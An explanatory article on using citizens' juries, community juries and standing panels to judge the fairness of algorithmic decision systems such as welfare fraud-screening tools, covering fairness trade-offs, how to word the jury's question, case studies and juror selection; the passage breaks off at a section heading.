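# Community juries and citizen panels for judging the fairness of algorithmic systems

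## What a citizen panel is and why fairness needs one

Government offices and companies use software to help make decisions about people, such as whose benefit claim to investigate, whom to shortlist for a job, and whether a defendant is likely to reoffend. A citizen panel is one way of judging whether such a system is fair. It brings together a small group of non-specialists, gives them time to learn how the system works and whom it affects, and asks them for a reasoned judgment. Political scientists call such a group a mini-public because its members deliberate on behalf of a larger population. The commissioner is the company, public body or research team that pays for the panel and receives its verdict.

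### Types of panel

The best-established type is the citizens' jury, a group of about 12 to 50 people whose make-up mirrors a population. They hear evidence for several days, then answer a set question, called the charge. Witnesses present the evidence. Some explain the subject as neutrally as they can, while others argue for a position. A facilitator runs the discussion. Česnulaitytė's *Models of representative deliberative processes*, a study for the OECD, counted 115 projects of this type up to early 2020, with an average of 34 participants. Apart from two long-running panels, they met for about four days. The count covers only projects that a public authority commissioned, so it leaves out juries that a company or a charity set up for itself.

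"Community jury" has two meanings. In Australian health research it is another name for a citizens' jury, and *Towards Evidence of Rigour in Empirical Deliberative Democratic Methods* (Frost, Aquino and colleagues, 2026) treats the two terms as equivalent. *Public values to guide childhood vaccination mandates*, a report on four such juries, describes groups of 10 to 15 people meeting for two to five days. Microsoft uses the term for a much shorter session in which people affected by a product meet the team building it, ask questions and propose changes. This is the relevant meaning for software products. Microsoft's *Responsible innovation* recommends that the session last at least an hour and a half to three hours. The experts who testify belong to the product team, so the jurors depend for their evidence on the people whose work they are judging. There is also little public evidence that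 anyone has used the method. Its entry on the *Responsible innovation toolkit* page of the OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI lists no use cases. Microsoft once included the method in its online guide for developers, but a later version omits it.

A standing panel meets over months or years, and its commissioner consults it repeatedly. *Do consumer voices in health‐care citizens’ juries matter?* describes such panels and councils as a variant of the citizens' jury in which the same jurors keep meeting. The Toronto Planning Review Panel, for example, had 28 members, whom the city chose by lottery. They met for 11 full days between 2015 and 2017 to advise the planning division, and spent four days learning about the subject before they deliberated. Standing panels are attractive for software because developers keep changing it after release.

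People often confuse these panels with focus groups. *The Social Functionality of Humor in Group-Based Research*, drawing on its authors' own juries on health inequalities, points out that a focus group is usually brief and may need little intervention from the person running it, whereas a citizens' jury can last for days and follows a fairly heavy structure. The RSA, a British charity that ran an early jury on automated decisions, adds that members of a focus group give their own opinions, while jurors question the experts, argue with them and with each other, and try to reach a conclusion on behalf of their community.

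A survey reaches far more people than a jury, but they answer unprepared. In April 2018 the RSA and the polling company YouGov surveyed 2,074 British adults. *Democratising decisions about technology* (RSA, 2019) reports that only 9% knew automated systems were used in criminal justice, yet 60% opposed their use there. At least half of the sample therefore objected to a practice they had only just heard of. Their objection may have been sound, but the survey cannot show whether they would still have objected after the practice was explained to them. A jury can show this, though with a much smaller sample. It also asks people to consider consequences for others as well as for themselves, as *Moving beyond the Court of Public Opinion* notes about a Canadian jury on paying for drugs for extremely rare diseases.

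A citizens' jury partly resembles a jury in a court of law. Both rest on the premise, stated in *Public perspectives on acquired brain injury rehabilitation and components of care*, that a random sample of people who hear the evidence can speak for the conscience and intelligence of the public. But a court jury decides what happened in one case under existing law, and its verdict has legal force, while a citizens' jury recommends what ought to happen and usually only advises. According to Participedia's *Citizens' Jury* (2010), an entry in an online encyclopaedia of public participation, some authorities promise in advance to carry out the recommendations, but most promise only to respond in some form.

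None of this applies to "jury learning", a technique for training software that Gordon, Patel and colleagues introduced in *Jury Learning* (2022). In this technique, a model predicts how individual people would label an item and combines the predictions into a verdict without any deliberation.

### Origins

Ned Crosby, an American political scientist, devised the citizens' jury in 1971 while writing a doctoral dissertation on social ethics. According to the Jefferson Center's *Our history*, he wanted a process that would strengthen both reason and empathy when citizens discussed a policy or assessed a candidate. He founded the Jefferson Center in Minnesota in 1974 to develop the process, and the first jury met that year to consider health care. Peter Dienel devised a very similar process, the planning cell, in Germany at almost the same time.

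Crosby's centre spent its first decade refining the method with a tiny staff. In the 1980s it ran more juries on policy, including one on water quality for a group of eleven Minnesota agencies and nonprofit organisations, and in the 1990s it held 22. It also used juries to assess election candidates' positions until 1993, when, according to Participedia, the American tax authority ruled the practice inappropriate for a nonprofit and threatened the centre's tax status. The resulting design is fairly strict. The Jefferson Center's *Components of a citizens jury* specifies three to six days of meetings and 15 to 24 jurors, enough for a range of views but few enough that quieter people are still heard.

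Health policymakers took up the method early. *Evaluating the use of citizens' juries in food policy* records that the Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank, ran juries of 12 to 16 people on regional and national health questions. The National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence, which advises the English health service on treatments, set up a Citizens Council. *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation* cites the council as a jury with a routine role in policy. Planning and infrastructure also became common subjects. In 2018, a jury in the Forest of Dean, in England, compared possible sites for a new hospital.

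Britain held many citizens' juries in the late 1990s and early 2000s, but Česnulaitytė reports that they had a poor reputation for both design and influence, and that they largely stopped around 2008. When interest revived a decade later, British organisers often preferred the term "citizens' assembly", which refers to a larger and longer process, probably because "jury" still had a bad reputation. Readers can therefore learn little about how well a process was run from the word "jury" in a company's or ministry's report.

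Juries on automated decisions began during that revival. In 2018 the RSA, with funding from the AI company DeepMind, gathered between 25 and 29 people for four days and asked them: "Under what conditions, if any, is it appropriate to use automated decision systems?" In February 2019 van der Veer, Riste and colleagues organised two five-day juries of 18 people each, in Manchester and Coventry, which they describe in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (2021). Facilitators from the Jefferson Center led both. The jurors were asked whether an AI system should explain its decisions even if that made the decisions less accurate. Such juries are still uncommon. In *Deliberating the algorithmic future* (2026), Pop Stefanija and Heyman could list only a handful of earlier ones, nearly all on broad subjects such as biometrics or data sharing rather than a particular system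 under development.

### Why statistics cannot settle fairness

Fairness has several reasonable measures, and a system can pass one while failing another. This is a reason to ask lay people about fairness, even though an analyst could measure it.

Suppose a welfare office uses a tool to decide which benefit applicants to investigate. The applicants fall into two groups of 1,000. The first group has 200 cases that merit investigation and the second has 100. In each group, the tool flags 70% of these cases and wrongly flags 10% of the other applicants.

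| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Cases that merit investigation | 200 | 100 |
| Rightly flagged | 140 | 70 |
| Wrongly flagged | 80 | 90 |
| Total flagged | 220 | 160 |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| Precision | 64% | 44% |

The false positive rate is the share of people who should not be flagged but are. It is the same in both groups, so an applicant who has done nothing wrong is equally likely to be flagged in either. Precision, the share of flagged people who were rightly flagged, is lower in the second group, where 56% of the people under investigation are there by mistake, compared with 36% in the first.

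No programming error lies behind this. Write *b* for the base rate (the share of a group that merits investigation), *c* for the share of those cases that the tool catches and *f* for the false positive rate. The ratio of right flags to wrong ones is then

*b* / (1 − *b*) × *c* / *f*

The first fraction is 200 / 800 in one group and 100 / 900 in the other, and the second is 0.7 / 0.1 = 7 in both. Multiplying them gives 1.75 correct flags for each wrong one in the first group and about 0.78 in the second. If the base rates differ and the tool flags anyone wrongly, equal error rates must produce unequal precision.

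The office could aim for equal precision instead, but the groups would then be unequal in another way. If its engineers cut the wrong flags in the second group from 90 to 40 without losing any of the right ones, precision would be 64% in both groups. The false positive rate in the second group would then be about 4%, and blameless applicants in the first group would be more than twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those in the second. The office could also keep the false positive rate at 10% in both groups and let the tool catch 40% of the cases in the first group and 90% in the second. Precision would then be 50% in both, but the tool would miss 120 of the 200 people in the first group whose cases merit investigation, compared with 10 of the 100 in the second.

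Arithmetic can show how much harm each choice does and to whom, but not which inequality matters more. That depends partly on what happens to people who are flagged. A telephone call is a small imposition on a blameless person, while a stopped payment may leave them unable to pay the rent. It also depends on where the base rates came from. If the office has investigated the first group more closely for years, it will have found more cases there, and the figure of 200 will partly reflect that closer scrutiny.

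People disagree about which algorithms are fair. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) compared opinions of algorithms that treat groups equally, algorithms that disadvantage a minority, and "affirmative" algorithms, designed to remedy past harm. For bail decisions, participants from racial minorities liked the affirmative algorithms as much as the equal ones, while participants from the majority rated them as badly as the discriminatory ones. Telling participants explicitly that the setting was unfair did not change their opinion of affirmative algorithms. This is good evidence that disputes about fairness are disputes about values, and that a briefing may not resolve them. The study did not test whether several days of argument with people from the other group would do more.

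### The case for and against lay judgment

If the choice is one of values, somebody has to make it. By default the developer does, often without noticing, by choosing which error to minimise. Developers have no special authority to decide how a welfare office should share out its mistakes. A panel that mirrors the public has a better claim, and its supporters argue that people will more readily accept a decision made by ordinary citizens. The reasoning, as Frost and colleagues set it out, is that a well-run jury indicates what the wider public would recommend if everyone could learn about the issue and discuss it.

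Lay people also know things that developers do not, such as what it is like to live on a benefit while an office investigates the claim. And experts can misjudge what the public values. In Manchester and Coventry, 31 of the 36 jurors preferred the most accurate system for diagnosing strokes even though it gave no explanation, but only 8 made the same choice for criminal justice. A general rule requiring explanations from every AI system would not have reflected this difference. Van der Veer and colleagues concluded that the public may care less about explanations in health care than professionals often assume.

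These two arguments favour different panels, though. Legitimacy calls for a cross-section of the population, which may include hardly anyone who has been through a benefit investigation, while knowledge of consequences calls for people about whom the system makes or informs decisions. The RSA tried to have both, and planned to test its jury's conclusions in two workshops with people whom automated decisions might hit hardest.

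The other main attraction of a citizen panel is its independence from the developer. Jurors have no product to sell or deadline to meet, and selecting them by lottery, or sortition, keeps out the lobbyists and campaigners whom governments already hear from. The independence of the organisers is less certain. DeepMind, which paid for the RSA's jury, had an interest in how the public saw AI. The RSA answered that it kept editorial control and that an independent advisory group assessed the jury's materials. Those are real protections, but a critic could fairly reply that the funder still had a say in which subjects got a jury.

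The first weakness of such panels is their small size. The RSA says its jurors were not statistically representative. Even a perfectly random sample of 24 people would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, compared with about 2 for the YouGov survey. The juries in Manchester and Coventry show how results can vary between small groups. They followed an identical programme with the same facilitators, and they voted similarly on three of the four cases. On software for recruiting staff, however, the Manchester jurors split equally among the three systems on offer, while 14 of the 18 in Coventry chose the same one. If the organisers had held only the Coventry jury, its verdict on recruitment would have looked like a settled public view. The reasons jurors give are therefore more useful than their vote counts.

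Jurors need less technical knowledge than it may seem, because they decide which error is worse, not how to build the tool. They still have to understand the errors, and that takes teaching. Some political theorists doubt that the public can follow complex policy well enough to contribute. The usual answer is that a jury gives people the information they lack and the time to absorb it. The RSA's jurors did raise a central issue when they asked how an algorithm could make accurate predictions about a community that its data left out. But Participedia notes that jurors often receive a lot of technical material in a short time and can find it confusing, especially when witnesses contradict each other. A two-hour session leaves little time to clear up that confusion.

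The most serious worry is that whoever writes the question, picks the witnesses and designs the exercises can steer the verdict without lying. The organisers of the Manchester and Coventry juries chose accuracy figures that gave jurors a clear choice, and those figures need not match how real systems perform. Choosing figures this way is sensible for studying a trade-off, but a commissioner could use the same freedom to make a favoured option look good. The format also influences jurors. Pop Stefanija and Heyman examined their own jury, in which about 20 Brussels residents considered a hypothetical AI system for rationing electricity during shortages. They found that the format gave non-experts a proper hearing, but also narrowed the problems they could raise and discouraged some ways of thinking about them.

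Organisers have checks against this. For example, outside reviewers look for bias in the materials, and the Jefferson Center asks jurors every day whether the staff are being fair. Frost and colleagues accept that no process can be wholly free of influence, and they judge juries by how close they come. These checks don't stop a commissioner from running an honest jury and then ignoring it while advertising that it consulted the public, which critics call participation-washing. According to Participedia, when a jury can only advise, it is essential that the commissioner commit beforehand to some form of response, so that jurors know what influence their work will have.

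## Choosing the format and wording the question

A commissioner's first decision is what the jury will be able to change. If a welfare office has already bought its tool and fixed the score at which an application gets flagged, jurors can do little more than comment on the letters that applicants receive. That may still be worth doing, but the office should tell jurors about this limit when it invites them. The Australian foundation newDemocracy, in its guide *What is a Citizens’ Jury?*, asks the convening authority to promise publicly that it will at least respond. Under guidance from New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC), the sponsoring body must act on the jurors' report or explain why it disagrees.

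### Whether to hold a jury, and when

Pop Stefanija and Heyman list three conditions for putting a question about an algorithm to a jury: the issue worries a broad community, someone has a real choice to make, and the choice involves trade-offs between values with no clearly right answer. Purely technical problems don't qualify. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Public Participation Guide* adds that the issue should affect the whole community and call for a representative decision.

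By these tests, a jury is a good way to choose between equal false positive rates and equal precision. Checking the tool's database for duplicate records is better left to an analyst, and deciding whether the tool breaks discrimination law to lawyers and courts. The choice is harder when a tool's errors fall almost entirely on a few hundred people. Such a case fails the EPA's test because most of the community has nothing at stake, but those few hundred people have a strong claim to be heard. Meeting with them would be more useful than convening a cross-section of the city.

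Timing is harder to get right. Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, reviewed 226 tools for developing AI responsibly and sorted them by user and by stage of development. Only 82 came with any evidence that their makers had validated them, and about a tenth of those 82 were for the communities that a system affects. Many of these help only after a system is released. One, for example, is a browser extension that tells people who may already be targeting them with political advertisements. At the earliest stage, when an organisation asks whether AI would improve on what it does now, the only validated tool they found for affected communities was Microsoft's community jury. Their standard for validation was low, since they accepted hypothetical case studies as well as pilots and reports of real use.

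A jury held early in a project can still stop it or change its purpose, but has little to examine. When the Brussels jury met to consider AI for rationing electricity, nobody had chosen a dataset, built a model or planned how to deploy one. The jurors kept asking what data the system would use and how it would reach its decisions, and the organisers had no definite answers. A jury held later can study real error rates, but by then the commissioner has spent money and made promises, and will be reluctant to start again.

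A commissioner who can hold two meetings can avoid much of this problem. The first, before any purchase, would cover whether to use software for the task at all and what it must never do. The second would follow a trial of the software on past cases and cover the errors it revealed. If there is only one meeting, the best time is probably after the trial and before the contract, when jurors have figures to look at and the commissioner can still decide not to buy.

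### Comparing the formats

The main choice is between a short session with the product team, a citizens' jury of several days and a standing panel. ICLD's *Citizen Juries*, from a Swedish centre for local democracy, calls the citizens' jury a relatively expensive method. Comparable prices are hard to find, but participants' time gives a rough guide to cost. The table assumes 12 people at a product-team session, 24 on a jury, and a standing panel the size of Toronto's, with 28 members meeting for 11 seven-hour days. The rate of £15 an hour is illustrative.

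| | Product-team session | Citizens' jury | Standing panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 1.5 to 3 hours | 3 to 5 days of 6 to 8 hours | 11 days over about two years |
| Total juror time | 18 to 36 hours | 432 to 960 hours | About 2,160 hours |
| Juror fees at £15 an hour | £270 to £540 | £6,480 to £14,400 | About £32,000 |
| Depth | A demonstration, questions and first reactions | Several witnesses, time to question them and time to argue | Repeated learning, including how earlier versions performed |
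| Independence | Low, because the developers supply the evidence | Higher, if an outside body recruits jurors and runs the meetings | Mixed, because members gain knowledge but may grow close to the commissioner |
| Power to change the design | Direct but informal, because the designers are in the room | Depends on the response that the commissioner has promised | Members can check what became of their earlier advice |

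Besides fees, the budget for a jury has to cover a venue, facilitators, recruitment and witnesses, and Pop Stefanija and Heyman warn that a jury takes much more preparation than other research methods. The time it takes may matter as much as the cost. newDemocracy recommends 30 to 40 jurors meeting for at least 40 hours and allows about six months for the whole process, so a team that updates its software every few weeks will have released several new versions before the jury reports.

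The cheap format is good enough for some questions. In two hours, twelve benefit claimants can tell a design team that a letter is frightening or that nobody will find the appeal button. But that is too little time for them to master two rival measures of fairness, hear from a critic of the tool and decide which group should bear more of its mistakes. If a company reports that participants in a two-hour session found its product fair, that is evidence only that they didn't object to what the company showed them.

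A standing panel costs the most in total, but about the same per day as a jury of similar size, and its members don't have to start from scratch each time. Some public bodies already have one. Amsterdam's Participation Council, for example, advises the city on welfare. Members who meet the same officials year after year may come to see problems as the officials do. Replacing a third of the members each year would limit this, but would require more teaching.

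### Microsoft's community jury

Microsoft designed its version of the community jury for software teams. It argues that designers who imagine how a product might affect other people are still limited by their own experience. A car-safety engineer, for example, has probably never felt what a school bus driver feels with 30 children on board. The jury therefore brings designers and the people their products affect into the same room.

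The team first recruits jurors who reflect the diversity of the community the product will serve, including people it will affect only indirectly. Besides the usual age, gender and ethnicity, Microsoft's list of traits to consider includes introversion, concern about privacy, and difficulties with speech, vision or movement. These additions make sense for a product that listens to people or watches them. For example, a voice assistant may work badly for someone with a stammer.

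The product team brings its engineers, designers and project managers, and any other specialists needed to answer the jurors' detailed questions. They explain the product and take questions. A neutral moderator then leads the brainstorming and deliberation, in which the jurors and the team work out solutions to the jurors' concerns. Jurors can comment on the proposed uses of the technology as well as on the design. The team should leave with a list of the jurors' concerns, some agreed changes and a better idea of what the community values.

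A three-hour session might include 15 minutes of introductions, 45 of explanation by the team, 45 of questions, 45 of deliberation and 30 on solutions. With 12 jurors, each would have less than four minutes for questions. In a 90-minute session divided the same way, each would have less than two. A team can save time by sending jurors a short description a week ahead, and by starting its explanation with the people the product fails rather than with the product's features.

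The procedure has two weaknesses that an organiser can reduce. The first is that every expert in the room works on the product. Inviting one outside critic, such as an adviser from a claimants' charity, would cost little. The second is that people who have been asked to help improve a product will find it awkward to say in the final step that nobody should build it, especially with its builders sitting across the table. The developers could leave the room while the jurors deliberate and write down their concerns, and the moderator could say at the start that "don't release it" is an acceptable conclusion.

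Microsoft launched the community jury as part of a toolkit for responsible innovation, together with a card game called Judgment Call and an exercise for predicting harms. The launch article is undated, but the launch probably took place between November 2019, the date in the credit of the article's photograph, and February 2021, when the World Economic Forum's *4 lessons on designing responsible, ethical tech* listed the method among Microsoft's tools. The photograph comes from Involve, an organisation that promotes public participation, and shows a public event in Britain rather than a product team with its jurors.

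The toolkit came from Microsoft's Ethics and Society team, which no longer exists. According to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, the team had about 30 members at its peak in 2020 and about seven after a reorganisation in October 2022, and on 6 March 2023 managers told the rest that the company was eliminating the team. Meyer (2023), in *Microsoft’s A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal*, repeated the news in Fortune, crediting Platformer. Microsoft did not dispute the report. It thanked the team for "trailblazing work" and said that it was putting more people into responsible AI overall, both in product teams and in a separate Office of Responsible AI.

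Platformer's account also suggests that a jury's findings might have had little influence inside the company. In a recording of the October meeting, a vice president told the team that senior leaders wanted OpenAI's newest models in customers' hands "at a very high speed". That same year the team had warned that Bing Image Creator, an image generator, could copy living artists' styles, and suggested blocking their names as prompts. Employees said that the company launched the tool without doing this, while Microsoft said that it had modified the tool in response to the team's concerns. A dozen outsiders meeting for one afternoon would probably have found it harder to slow a release than full-time staff did.

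The OECD's catalogue still listed no use case for the community jury in January 2026, but the method may have been used more than this suggests. The catalogue relies on users to submit cases, and companies may well hold such sessions without publicising them. However, sessions that nobody has described provide no evidence of how well the method works. Microsoft was still calling the toolkit "early-stage" in October 2024. Some time before May 2026, it dropped both the community jury and the card game from its guidance but kept the harms exercise, which a product team can do without meeting anyone from outside.

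### How the charge narrows the verdict

Whoever writes the jury's question rules out some verdicts in advance. Citizen Network's *DIY Democracy*, a guide for local groups, contrasts "how do we best stop poverty?" with "how much should we increase benefits by?" The second question assumes that higher benefits are the answer and leaves jurors to choose only the amount, so a juror who thinks that rents or wages are the real problem has nothing relevant to say.

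The guide prefers the first question because it invites a wider range of views. But a jury that spends four days on a question as broad as how to stop poverty may produce thirty recommendations, most of them for bodies that never asked for its advice. The *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework* (2022), a proposal for checking AI projects, advises that a citizens' jury works best when it has a clearly defined question. It also warns that the organisers' framework may determine in advance how jurors evaluate the issue. Organisers can follow both pieces of advice by writing a charge that names the office, the system and the choice to be made, but leaves every answer available, including the one the commissioner would least like to hear.

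Suppose a city asks its jury this:

> How can the city make the best use of its fraud-detection algorithm to protect taxpayers while treating genuine claimants fairly?

Most officials would miss the problems with this wording. "Make the best use of" assumes that the city will use the algorithm. "Fraud-detection" describes what the vendor hopes the tool does, but the tool only picks out applications for a closer look, and many of these will contain an honest mistake or no mistake at all. "Protect taxpayers" mentions a benefit of the tool but none of its drawbacks, and implies that taxpayers and claimants are different people, though many claimants pay tax. "Genuine claimants" suggests that the others are cheats. "Fairly" is so vague that the jury could answer with a principle everyone already accepts, such as that the tool should not discriminate.

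A usable version might read:

> The welfare office is considering software that would help it choose which benefit applications to investigate. Should the office use it? If so, on what conditions? If not, how should the office choose?

This version describes the task without praising the tool and treats refusal as an ordinary answer. The last part matters because the office has to pick applications somehow. Caseworkers who pick them by instinct also make mistakes and may treat some groups worse than others, so a jury that rejects the software should have to compare it with the real alternative. The words "if any" similarly allowed the RSA's jury to refuse.

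The word "conditions" still needs some content, or the jury will again answer in generalities. Two or three follow-up questions can supply it:

- If the tool can't achieve both, which matters more: that blameless applicants in every group run the same risk of being flagged, or that a flag is equally reliable in every group?
- How many blameless people would it be acceptable to investigate in order to find one case that merits it?
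- What would the office have to see in the first year to make it stop using the tool?

An engineer can act on the answers to these questions. If jurors accept at most two needless investigations for each justified one, precision must be at least a third, and the office can check whether the tool meets that standard in each group. The tool in the previous section's example would pass in both groups, with precision of 64% and 44%. If jurors accepted at most one needless investigation for each justified one, precision would have to be at least half, and the tool would fail in the second group.

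The charge also has to be true. If the office has signed the contract and will not cancel it, "is considering" is a lie, and jurors will resent it when they find out. An honest charge would be "The office will use this software for a year. What should it measure during that time, and what results should make it stop using it?" This charge gives the jury less power but is accurate about how much it has.

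Agreeing on the wording is the slowest part of negotiating a jury with a government body, according to newDemocracy. A useful test is to show the draft to a fraud investigator and to an adviser who represents claimants. The charge should permit the answer each of them prefers. If either says the question has already been decided, the wording needs more work.

### The Brussels electricity jury

The Brussels jury shows what can happen when organisers close off a question. It was part of a research project by social scientists, computer scientists and lawyers on how AI might share out electricity during a brownout, when there is not enough power for everyone. The imagined system would decide which households got electricity and how much. The researchers wanted to know what residents would require of the system and which limits it must never cross.

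An outside organisation with experience of citizen participation ran the process, though the researchers had a say in the charge, the scenario and the choice of witnesses. Online and street campaigns recruited 100 volunteers, and a lottery adjusted for demographic balance selected 20 of them. These jurors were to be paid to attend three eight-hour weekend sessions. Fourteen came to the first session, 12 to the second and 9 to the third, so the organisers got 280 of the 480 hours of jurors' time they had planned for.

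The jurors spent about a third of the programme learning. Each received a folder of plain-language material to take home, and two academics, a computer scientist and a legal scholar, appeared as witnesses to explain algorithms and law. No witness had shared scarce electricity with neighbours. The organisers could have invited members of local energy-sharing schemes but did not, partly for practical reasons and partly, as Pop Stefanija and Heyman admit, because of their own assumptions about who counts as an expert.

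In one exercise, jurors wrote stories of at most 15 lines about a good or bad future with the system in place, and illustrated them with an AI image generator. In another, they had to decide which of two fictional households should have priority during a brownout, knowing very little about either. The discussion became emotional, and jurors appealed to solidarity, vulnerability and equity. The researchers sensed that jurors felt some of these dilemmas might be too complex for an AI system to resolve.

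That thought raises the question of whether to use AI for the task at all. While planning the jury, the researchers had told the facilitators to discourage discussion of it. One juror noticed and complained in a questionnaire that the process was biased at many levels, above all because there was "no debate about if AI is necessary, [or] desirable to use … at all".

Pop Stefanija and Heyman explain that they thought the question legitimate, but needed a narrower focus because their collaborative project was about AI. Their method, "guidance ethics", also narrowed the discussion. Participants learn about a technology, identify whom it affects and what values are at stake, and then propose ways of introducing it responsibly. Because the method is based on the assumption that the technology will be introduced, it leaves no room to ask whether it should be.

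The researchers criticize this decision severely, writing that the restriction was not neutral and denied jurors the chance to define the problem for themselves. They acknowledge a risk of participation-washing and of using participants' voices to reach a predetermined goal. They also point out that no public concern about AI rationing existed before they recruited people to discuss it. They had started with a technical solution and assembled a public around it, which they think may reinforce the habit of finding problems to fit a technology.

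The researchers' decision to limit the discussion was partly defensible. Every charge leaves something out, and a project funded to study how AI might ration power can't be expected to spend its three days on whether Brussels should build more power stations. But they could have stated the limit in the charge, so that jurors could object to it on the first morning or decline to take part. Leaving it to the facilitators meant that people who were supposed to be neutral had to steer the discussion. It also made the verdict harder to interpret, because the conditions jurors set for an AI system don't show whether they wanted one.

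The jury's final product was a ranking of household types and values, together with seven principles. According to these, the system must:

- guarantee everyone's primary needs;
- redistribute in favour of disadvantaged people;
- not cut anyone off without checking their situation;
- exclude certain discriminatory data;
- collect as little data as it can while still working properly;
- be open to audit and explained in common language;
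- take users' objections into account.

Pop Stefanija and Heyman hoped that a jury would improve on the abstract lists that experts and companies write about AI, but they note that, ironically, theirs produced another such list. They blame the early stage of the technology and the limits of the project, and suggest that a jury on a more mature system might do better. They also suspect that aiming for consensus hid useful disagreements.

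Their verdict is a little harsh on the jurors. The rule against cutting people off without a check is a real design requirement, since it would forbid fully automatic disconnection, and a system that accepts objections needs someone to receive them and the power to reverse a decision. The more serious problem is that the principles conflict and are not ranked. To redistribute in favour of disadvantaged people, the system must identify them by collecting data on income, illness or disability, but another principle is to collect as little data as possible. An engineer would have to decide how much privacy to give up for how much solidarity, which is the kind of choice the jury was there to make. A narrower charge could have put that choice to the jurors directly, for example by asking whether households should have to disclose a medical condition to keep their power on.

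## Choosing the jurors

A welfare office that wants a jury on its screening tool can recruit a cross-section of the city, people who claim benefits, or a mixture. The best choice depends on the question the jury has to answer. Whether the city should use such software at all concerns every resident, while claimants are the best judges of whether the letter announcing an investigation is clear. Choosing between equal false positive rates and equal precision sets a rule for the whole city, but only claimants are harmed by the tool's mistakes. Most questions about fairness similarly involve both groups, so a mixture suits them best.

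Survey evidence suggests that jurors who are not claimants would misjudge what claimants want, even if they can imagine being wrongly accused of fraud.

### How well non-claimants understand claimants

*Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) reports three online studies with 3,249 participants. In the first two, participants considered AI programs that would usually decide benefit claims faster than public servants but wrongly reject more people. They marked their preference on a scale from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). Some answered for themselves. Others were asked to answer as a member of the other group, with claimants answering as non-claimants and vice versa, so the researchers could compare their guesses with that group's real answers.

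| | United States, February 2022 | United Kingdom, September 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 987, about 20% of them claimants | 1,462, 48% of them claimants |
| Time saved by the AI | 1 to 6 weeks out of 8 | 0 to 3 weeks out of 4 |
| Extra wrongful rejections | 5% to 30% | 0% to 20% |
| Claimants' willingness to let the AI decide | 5.9 points below non-claimants' | 5.7 points below non-claimants' |
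| Non-claimants' guesses about claimants | 6.4 points too high | 4.2 points too high |
| Claimants' guesses about non-claimants | 4.8 points too low | 0.9 points too low, which could be chance |

The American non-claimants guessed, on average, that claimants felt much as they did themselves. The British non-claimants allowed for only about a quarter of the real difference, even though the researchers paid them three pence for every guess within five points of the claimants' average. Over 20 guesses, this could have added 60p to a fee of £1.60. The researchers found no credible evidence that people guessed better if they knew a claimant, had claimed other benefits or expected to claim in future.

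In the third study, 800 Americans chose between pairs of AI programs. Claimants gave wrongful rejections nearly as much weight as non-claimants did, but gave speed only about half as much weight. A non-claimant juror who defends the tool because it pays claimants sooner may therefore be defending something that claimants value less than the juror does.

The Max Planck Institute's *Automatically disadvantaged* (2025), which announced the results, presents them as a gap in trust in AI and calls for vulnerable groups to take part in developing such systems. The first two studies actually measured willingness to let an AI decide. The average gaps are also modest, and none of the studies covered how errors should be distributed between groups. More importantly for juries, participants answered alone, without hearing from any claimants. Several days of discussion might correct their misjudgments,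 but probably only if claimants take part.

### The arithmetic of small juries

A lottery among the whole population doesn't guarantee that. If a group makes up a share *p* of the population, the chance that a simple random draw of *n* people misses it completely is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If jurors are drawn at random, a jury of 18 has about a 40% chance (0.95¹⁸) of including no one from a group that makes up 5% of the population. For a jury of 40, the chance is about 13%. The chance of including at least two members of the group is only 23% with 18 jurors and 60% with 40. A jury needs 59 people to bring the risk of missing the group below 5%. People whom a tool has wrongly flagged may be rarer still. If they are 1% of adults, a jury of 18 will include none of them 83% of the time.

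The simplest remedy is a quota, which reserves a minimum number of seats for people with a given trait. Organisers usually set quotas for several traits, such as age, gender and education, but can't set one for every combination. Two genders, four age bands, three levels of education and five ethnic groups make 120 combinations, far more than the seats on any jury. *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation* (2024) points out that the number of such quotas can grow exponentially, until no panel can meet them all. Organisers therefore tend to set quotas for each trait separately, which means a jury can have the right number of women and the right number of claimants without including any female claimants.

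A proportional quota gives a group that makes up 5% of the population one seat out of 18, and one person can't speak for a whole group. A claimant with a lifelong disability and one who lost a job last month may disagree on most questions. The only claimant on a jury may also prefer not to discuss their experience with 17 strangers, and the other jurors may treat whatever that person says as the view of all claimants.

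Oversampling, which means giving a group more seats than its share of the population, solves much of this problem. With eight claimants on a jury of 24, each discussion group of six can have two, who can disagree with each other. The jury then no longer mirrors the city, but this is usually worth accepting because its vote count would be weak evidence anyway. The organiser should fix and publish the number of reserved seats before recruitment starts, so that it can answer accusations of stacking the jury.

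A third option is to hold separate sessions for affected people. They may speak more freely among others in the same position, and they can more easily spare an evening than four days. But the main jury may get only a summary of what they said and be unable to question them.

### The Citizens' Biometrics Council

In 2020 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, convened a Citizens' Biometrics Council to consider technologies such as facial recognition, and used both separate sessions and seats on the main panel. The institute's report, *The Citizens' Biometrics Council* (2021), cites research showing that many leading facial recognition algorithms were less accurate for ethnic minorities and women, particularly Black women. A council that mirrored the British population would have included very few Black women.

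The institute had a market research agency recruit people to match a list of criteria, rather than choosing them by lottery. The criteria included age, gender, ethnicity, disability, social background and attitudes to the use of data. The plan was for 30 members in Bristol and 30 in Manchester. The pandemic interrupted the workshops and some members withdrew, so the institute recruited a few more people to keep the group diverse. In the end, 50 people took part in most of the workshops.

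Alongside the council, the institute set up three "Community Voices" groups, for people from minority ethnic groups, disabled people and LGBTQI+ people. The organisers recruited seven to twelve members for each through charities and community groups. Each group met for about two hours before the main workshops to suggest what the council should consider, and for another two hours afterwards to review its findings. At least one person from each group also sat on the council. The organisers sensibly asked all members to draw on their own experience rather than act as spokespeople for a demographic group.

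This design gave people at greater risk influence over the agenda and the report, and at least three seats in the deliberation itself. The institute credits the groups with strengthening the council's discussion of bias and discrimination. It is hard to tell how much difference they made, since no council ran without them for comparison. The groups were also chosen fairly broadly, and women had none of their own despite the evidence on accuracy. A welfare office with trial results could be more precise by holding its separate session with the people its tool wrongly flags most often.

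### From the invitation to the pool

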